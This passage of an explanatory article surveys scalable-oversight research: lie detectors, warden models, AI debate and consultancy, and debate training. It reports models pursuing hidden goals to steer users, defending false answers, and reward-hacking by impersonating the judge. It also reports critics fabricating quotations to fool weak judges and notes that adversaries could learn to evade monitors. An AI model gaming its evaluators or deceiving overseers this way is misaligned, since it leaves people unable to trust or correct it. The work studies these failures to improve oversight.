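| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | −0.07 |

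Haiku's verdicts were useful on the first test but not on the second, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to challenge the harder answers. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. It accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), but those mistakes were probably on harder questions.

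### Treating omissions as bad news

Checking also helps an overseer learn from an advisor that never lies but chooses what to mention. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a listener can learn the whole truth from such an advisor. To do so, the listener must be able to verify the advisor's claims and must assume that anything left out is bad for the advisor's case.

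The security advisor in the Crawford-Sobel example wants the company to spend $80,000 too much. With cheap talk, the company spent only $180,000 when the right budget was $300,000. If the advisor can document real needs but can't forge documents, the company can decide to fund only what the documents prove. The advisor would like $380,000 but can prove a need for only $300,000, so it does best to document all of it, and the company sets the right budget.

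The same scepticism would help against the model in *Verification Required* that stopped fabricating claims and began leaving out drawbacks. But the listener has to know which way the advisor is biased and what it could have disclosed. If the advisor may not know about a drawback, its silence doesn't prove that one exists. If the advisor's goal is hidden, the listener can't tell which omissions are suspicious. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisors with opposed interests can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication, since each advisor has a reason to disclose what the other leaves out.

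### Early experiments on language models

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to detect lies by asking the model unrelated questions. After a model made a suspect statement, the researchers asked it 48 fixed yes/no questions, rewinding the conversation to just after the statement before each one. Some questions were about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some were about simple facts and some were nonsense. A statistical classifier, trained on GPT-3.5's replies after true statements and after lies, then estimated whether the statement was a lie. The detector didn't need access to the model's activations or to the truth about the statement. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

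| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 told to lie, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Other models told to lie (Alpaca, Vicuna) | 0.88, 0.80 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised the last figure to 0.74. The detector seems to have picked up the model's readiness to keep lying more than the lie itself. Across a range of prompts, its score correlated at 0.84 or higher with how often the model lied in its next answers, and it could miss a lie if the model was then told to be truthful. A strategic advisor that lies once and then behaves normally might therefore go undetected. Choosing a cut-off score for a new setting can also require labeled examples.

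In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model cross-examined another about a factual claim. The examiner could be the same model with a different prompt. It asked a batch of questions, followed up for up to five turns, and then judged the claim correct or incorrect. For instance, one model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage, but when asked "Who is the Greek god of marriage?" it answered Hymenaeus. The examiner caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its errors.

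The errors in that comparison were mistakes, which a model may not repeat when the question changes. A consistent misconception or a planned lie would be harder to expose. Both studies also used models several generations old, so their detection rates may not apply to current models.

### People as examiners

People have found it hard to do better than a mostly reliable advisor by questioning it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly.

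Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by copying the model's direct answers. The half who also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it scored 73%, and the others scored 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

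Questioning did sometimes work. The team read the 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information from the answers to several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

The second experiment gave people more time and let them use the internet. In the version that Recchia and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into each answer.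 They scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing justifies only a little extra confidence if the search would usually miss an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no contradiction should raise confidence only to 79%. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would sometimes grow more confident in a wrong answer, but over many wrong answers their confidence (measured in log-odds, as in the study) would fall on average, whereas the participants' confidence rose.

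The guidance may have failed because much of it was misleading. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These results seem at odds with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its transcripts. On factual questions from the benchmark MMLU, people had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Their accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that much of the gain may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. It doesn't show that questioning the model made them less accurate, because people probably send more messages about questions they find hard.

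A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can do better than either would alone, without scrutinizing the model at all. If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those the person knows, the pair will be right 79% of the time. The gain disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows. On the other task in the 2022 experiment, which asked questions about long stories that people had no time to read, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy.

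### A second model that warns the user

Another approach is to have a second model watch the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with an AI assistant in four situations: hiring a candidate, giving a coding agent access to files, choosing a business strategy and picking an investment fund. In half of each person's conversations, the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", the weaker model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block or change the assistant's messages.

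The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the situations and 19 points in hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

The team also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with language models as the users. In the main comparison, the adversary achieved its hidden goal 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden as weak as the user it protected reduced this to 13.5%, and one as strong as the adversary reduced it to 10.8%. Spotting pressure in a conversation may take less ability than finding the right answer to a hard question. The human participants could also see the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs, so after a warning they could go back to evidence they were able to judge. The people researching surgery and Lojban had no such evidence.

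No adversary in these experiments had been trained to get past a warden. An adversary with that training might learn to avoid the tactics that trigger warnings, much as models trained against a lie detector learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

Wardens also raise false alarms. When the assistant was honest, participants with a warden made the recommended choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged a fair discussion of two candidates as steering. If a bad decision does the same harm in either case, a 35-point benefit with dishonest assistants outweighs an 8.6-point loss with honest ones only if at least one assistant in five is dishonest. In the simulations, where the loss with honest assistants was 14.8 points, the threshold is about two in five. The true loss may be smaller, because some participants who refused an honest coding agent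 access to a folder offered it the specific files it needed instead.

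## Having two advisors argue before a judge

In a debate, two advisors defend different answers before a judge, and each wins only if the other loses. Both therefore have a stake in the outcome, unlike a warden, which has no answer of its own to defend and loses nothing when its warning is wrong. Because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, a judge who knows less than either might be able to find the truth. Experiments have had mixed results, mostly because the judges in different experiments could see and check very different things.

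### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Two models receive a question, and each chooses its own answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the model that contributed more true and useful information. A model can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent made several.

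Suppose a judge asks two advisors where to go on holiday. One says Alaska. The other says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows one line of argument instead of comparing every possible destination.

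A debate can also reduce a claim that is too big to check to one that the judge can check. Suppose an advisor claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The advisor must say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and at least one of those figures has to be wrong. Its opponent points to a wrong one, the advisor splits that half again, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

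Debate depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose an honest debater beats a liar with probability w, and two honest debaters, or two liars, are evenly matched. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins half the time by being honest and 1 − w of the time by lying. Against a liar, it wins w of the time by being honest and half the time by lying. If w is above ½, honesty is the better choice against either opponent. If w is below ½, lying is better against either, and rewarding models for winning would teach them to lie.

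Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, but part of that gain came from narrowing the choice from ten digits to two. A closer comparison with the 59.4% comes from a version where the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest program won 74.4% of those debates.

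The liar in this game could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs this kind of evidence. Two advisors can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The researchers also worry that people might side with whichever advisor says what they already believe.

### Consultancy as a baseline

To test whether judges do better after hearing two opposing advisors than after hearing one, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask it questions. In most experiments, researchers assign the advisor the right answer in half the sessions and a wrong one in the rest.

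That choice can make debate look better than it is. Let a be the share of sessions in which the advisor argues for the right answer, s the chance that it persuades the judge when it is right, and t the chance that it persuades the judge when it is wrong. With two possible answers,

judge's accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge believes nearly everything it hears, so s and t are both 0.9. If the researchers assign sides at random, a is ½ and the judge is right 50% of the time. If the same advisor chooses its own answer and is right on 80% of questions, the judge is right 74% of the time. If the judge were right 65% of the time after a debate, debate would be 15 points more accurate than consultancy with assigned sides, but nine points less accurate than consultancy in which the advisor chooses.

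Fabien Roger proposed the version with free choice, *open consultancy*, in 2024. It is the fairer baseline for an overseer who would otherwise just ask the model, since users don't ordinarily tell a model to defend the wrong answer half the time. Assigned consultancy is still a useful measure. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A strategic advisor can save its lies for the questions that matter, so its overseer needs to know t, which can be high even when the average result under open consultancy is good.

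### Results up to 2024

Early experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had time only to scan the story did no better with the arguments than without them.

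The group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their side, and a larger one if that side was wrong. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could see the story and the passages the writers had picked out. They were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. The team also tried incentives under which judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges then gave wrong answers 13.7% of the time without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

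Debate did better once researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters wrote freely and quoted the text as evidence. Judges could question them and gave probabilities instead of a verdict, so they could admit when a debate had taught them little. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human, but Kenton and colleagues note that it was ineffective when GPT-4 replaced them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got debates between language models to work on the same kind of question. Their human judges were up to 88% accurate, and more persuasive models made the judges more accurate.

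Kenton and colleagues then ran debates on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and four language models as judges. On questions about a text that only the debaters could read, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or unaided guessing. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than it had alone. All the judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

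The results were weaker on maths, science and logic questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat assigned consultancy, but compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 judged better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemma 7B was perhaps too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

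Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with an open form of debate, in which one advisor chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy when the text was hidden from them, and about equally accurate with either format otherwise. But the two formats led to different mistakes. Judges of a debate were much better at rejecting an advisor's wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting its right one. That trade is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

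The experiment gave the 2018 premise some support, since every debating model won more often when it argued for the right answer. But developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

### A critic that beats the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with a baseline of open consultancy. In the debates, both advisors choose their position. A *proposer* solves a problem, and a *critic*, another instance of the same model, says whether the solution is right. Both then argue their case to a weaker judge, which can see the whole problem and must accept or reject the solution. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

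The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that agrees with everything scores poorly on this measure. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the advisors wrote.

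| Advisors and judge | Problems | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge did its own check, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82%, 31% |
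| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67%, 53% |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points, so the size of these effects depends partly on the prompt's wording. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

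The pairings that gained from debate differed in two ways from those that didn't. Their critics were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than their judges were without a critic, while the critics in the two failed pairings were barely better or slightly worse. The judges in the failed pairings also did far less of their own checking once a critic was present, and summarised its objection instead. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, we can't tell from this experiment which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

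A further test supports the idea that debate helps more when the critic is stronger than the judge. The team replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, which is as strong as the advisors, and had it judge the same transcripts. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but its score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.

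The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as those who also read the rebuttals. Advocacy for the other side did not help the way criticism did. When two consultants each defended their own solution to the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse.

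*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds maths problems, and its results show why the choice of baseline matters. With the gpt-oss pairing, the judge scored 0.746 under debate and 0.682 under consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. The proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score, and the critic only brought it back to about where it started. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.690 under debate, 0.535 under consultancy and 0.641 with the solution alone, so debate's gain over the solution alone was about a third of its gain over consultancy.

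The update also suggests that judges often follow the critic even when it is wrong. For example, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent judging is rubber-stamping. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only verdicts the judge got right.

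One reader objected that the format was just a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate, and the team agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Neither advisor had to defend a claim it believed to be false, so the results apply better to advisors that make honest mistakes than to ones that lie.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can change the minds of people who start with a mistaken view. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that few people know well. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe a false claim about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. In each part of the experiment, roughly half the participants held the correct general belief.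 Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements in three short turns each.

The team collected 507 human judgments. Among people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead. But its final accuracy was only modestly better than a coin toss, and more than half of the rise would have come from bringing misled people back to 50%.

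Combining several people's verdicts after the debate helped more. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question first brought no further improvement. Across people who had judged alone or in groups, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were about a quarter of the total.

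Language models gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These last results are hard to interpret because the instruction also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so they may have been balancing two instructions instead of weighing evidence.

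In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied people with firm opinions about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisors and could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question it. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

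Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy affected them differently. People with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's advantage over consultancy was too small to be significant among sceptics. The advantage was larger among people with mainstream views mainly because the single advisor misled them so badly.

In this experiment too, the consultant argued for an assigned answer, but we can roughly estimate how open consultancy would have done. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth and in 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. By the formula for consultancy, an advisor that chose its own side would have matched debate's 70.1% if it was right about 70% of the claims. GPT-4o may well have been that accurate with the sources in front of it. This estimate overstates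 open consultancy's accuracy if the claims the model gets wrong are also the ones on which people are easiest to mislead.

### Asking the advisors to settle it themselves

In a debate, the judge has to settle a dispute between two advisors who both know more than the judge does. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had the advisors try to resolve the dispute themselves first. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. They talk for up to five turns, and after each exchange both can keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

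The team used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the better consultant | 64.6% |

The debates gave these judges no useful information about which side to believe. One of the two consultants was always right, so guessing between them would have scored 50%. The comparison with the judge alone is misleading because it makes debate seem to have helped a great deal.

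Disagreement resolution did better because it hardly relied on the judge. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreements, so the result depended on which advisor conceded. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as advisors, the judge reached 67.6% accuracy, slightly above the 64.9% from always following Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached only 56.5%, below the 64.4% from always following Claude.

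Jiang and colleagues also tested judges of different strengths on the GPT-4o and Claude pairing. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate. The two stronger tiers of judge did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate, presumably because they could learn something from the arguments.

An overseer that knows the correct answers to a few questions can use them to find the better consultant, then follow that consultant on the rest. It could do the same with Berti-Equille's panels of AI agents. If one consultant is right on 65% of disagreements and the other on 35%, checking 20 disagreements will identify the better one about 91% of the time.

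Disagreement resolution also assumes that both advisors are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues consider debate equally vulnerable to a dishonest model, but their method seems to have an extra weakness. A dishonest advisor can hold its position until an honest one gives in, and the judge will then almost certainly accept the false answer they agreed on. In a debate, the honest advisor can't concede, so the judge at least sees an objection.

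### What each judge could see and check

Debates differ in what new information they give the judge and in whether the judge can tell if it is genuine. Most of the results fit this pattern.

| Experiment | What the judge could see | What the judge could check | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | The story for a few minutes, and key passages | The arguments against the story | No gain |
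| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | Only the passages that debaters quoted | That the quotations were real | Gain for all but the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | The whole question | Whatever it could work out itself | Small gain, none, or a loss |
| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and the solution | The critic's counterexamples | Gain if the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked |
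| Rahman and colleagues | The claim, and arguments citing sources | Answers to its own questions | Gain of 7 points |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Short arguments about unfamiliar subjects | Very little | Gain of 16 points from a low start |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert arguments far beyond its ability | Almost nothing | No better than a coin |

When the text is hidden, an advisor that quotes the decisive passage gives the judge a fact that the other side's rhetoric cannot remove. The digit game works the same way, with pixels instead of quotations. This setup shows that rival advisors will bring out evidence, but it is weaker evidence on whether a judge can detect a lie after seeing everything relevant. The results from Kenton and colleagues' judges show that an overseer who can read the source should do so instead of relying on a debate.

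A debate can help even a judge who has access to all the information, by showing where to look. For example, finding an input that makes a program fail may take a strong model, but running the program on that input by hand takes much less skill. A judge can therefore benefit from a critic more capable than itself, provided it checks the critic's claims. A judge who has all the information but can't follow any single step of the argument can only guess, like the judges in the comparison with disagreement resolution.

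Carro and colleagues' human judges fit this pattern less well, because they improved even though they had little to check. Their accuracy started below 50%, so hearing a competent case for the other side could help them even if they couldn't tell which case was better. Rahman and colleagues' judges started above 50% and gained less.

### A test to run before relying on a debate

These results suggest a test that an overseer can run on questions with known answers. The questions should resemble the ones that matter and include many that the proposer gets wrong.

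1. Show the judge each proposed answer with no argument attached, and have it accept or reject the answer. Have the critic do the same separately. Work out Youden's index, J, for both. If the critic's J is no higher than the judge's, a debate will probably not help.
2. Add the critic's argument and have the judge decide again. Compare the result with the judge's verdicts on the bare answers, because a comparison with consultancy may only show that one-sided advocacy does harm. A single critique is enough, since later rounds have rarely changed the outcome.
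3. On some questions, instruct the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Count how often the judge follows it.

The third step is needed because ordinary accuracy can't distinguish a judge that checks the critic from one that copies it. The formula for consultancy applies again, with *a* now standing for how often the critic is right. Suppose a judge is 70% accurate alone and the critic is right 85% of the time. A judge that always copies the critic is also right 85% of the time. A judge that checks, and follows the critic 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, is right 85.5% of the time, which is almost the same accuracy.

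If the critic then starts to lie and is right on only 30% of questions, the copying judge's accuracy falls to 30%, while the checking judge's falls to 69%, about the same as without help. An overseer who finds that the judge is only copying can save money by dropping the judge and using the critic's verdicts directly, but should then treat the critic as a single untrusted advisor.

With 100 planted arguments, the overseer can estimate to within about 10 percentage points how often the judge follows a wrong critic. The true rate may be higher, because a model trained to be honest may argue half-heartedly when asked to defend a falsehood. A model with its own reasons to deceive, or one that has learned from thousands of debates what this judge finds convincing, could be considerably more persuasive.

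## Training debaters against a weak judge

The language models in the debates described so far were prompted to argue. The 2018 proposal was to also train models over many debates, using *reinforcement learning* to make winning behavior more likely in later ones. This training is meant to produce a model that gives better answers, but it can also teach *judge hacking*, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right.

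A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on reading-comprehension questions where the researchers assigned each debater one of two answers to defend. In more recent experiments, the model produces its own answers and researchers measure whether they improve, since a developer would eventually use those answers.

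### When a judge's verdicts reward the truth

Suppose a model solves problems and earns a reward equal to the chance that the judge accepts its solution. A right solution earns the judge's sensitivity and a wrong one earns 1 minus its specificity, so

reward for a right solution − reward for a wrong one = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = J

Training therefore favours right solutions as long as the judge's Youden's index, J, is positive. But J depends on the solutions the model writes, and training changes those. A judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. If the model starts adding a note that an examiner has already approved the solution, the judge might then accept 98% of right solutions and 93% of wrong ones. The note would raise the average reward for a wrong solution by 53 points, more than the 50 points the model would gain by getting the answer right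 without the note. Once every solution carries the note, J falls to 0.05, and training gives the model little extra reward for doing the mathematics correctly.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. (Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with open consultancy.) The DeepMind team used competition mathematics, so that they could check every answer, but kept the correct answers out of the debate training. Each round had three steps:

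1. A generator reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the generator and the critic, and the rewards from both roles updated its weights. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon surpassed it.

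For comparison, the team trained a generator alone against the same judge, and another on the correct answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training on correct answers beat the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate made up 2.1 of them. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the ratio of the two:

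PGR = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

That percentage is less certain than the ranking. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, and 66% if the true peak for correct answers were at the bottom of its 95% interval. The peak for correct answers comes from a single run. Both intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the team treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

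### A judge that stays reliable

The decline after the peak matters more than the two points. When the generator trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less and less correlated with whether the answers were right.

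With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The table shows each method at its best point in training, which the team needed the correct answers to find. A developer who relies on an AI judge doesn't have those answers and sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy peaks, so stopping at 72.6% would take luck. With debate, stopping at almost any point after accuracy levels off gives a result close to the best one.

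Hacking is hard to avoid because a trick that fools the judge tends to work on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. When the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the generator learned to win the judge's approval faster but was less accurate on new problems. Two other remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up hacking, and making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy without stopping the later decline.

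The team also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached a similar peak. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model already has, so this was an easy test of whether debate can correct a strategic advisor.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

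In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post about the same experiment, report that accuracy then collapsed. This may follow from the formula for J. If the critic always wins, the generator earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, so J is zero and the reward no longer favours right answers. The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that withstands any attack.

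The team therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked, and the team tested none above 150. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy did not fall. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

Even with a limit, training did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened whether the prompt told it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against the generator. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that it may lie, because a developer would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the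 rest of the debate. By the same reasoning, nobody should reuse such a critic as a trusted reviewer.

A weaker judge makes a dishonest critic more dangerous. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy nearly up to the level with the normal judge, though the extra round did not improve accuracy when the normal judge was used.

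Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, but used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training. The generator again became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and did so more as training went on. The generator can improve even while the critic exploits the judge. If a judge swayed by such criticisms accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, J is still 0.15, so the generator still does better by being right. But the judge's verdicts would be nearly useless for finding out whether a particular solution was correct.

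The judge also limits how much an honest critic can contribute. In a separate test, the DeepMind team trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict.

### Whether the critic needs training too

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers have looked for a cheaper way to compare designs. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, replaced training with selection. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, which came to more than 50,000 texts and about $500. A weaker judge scored the results. The team then calculated what would happen if the generator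 drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. A larger n stands in for more training. If r is a solution's rank among all N, with the judge's favourite ranked N, the chance of choosing it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

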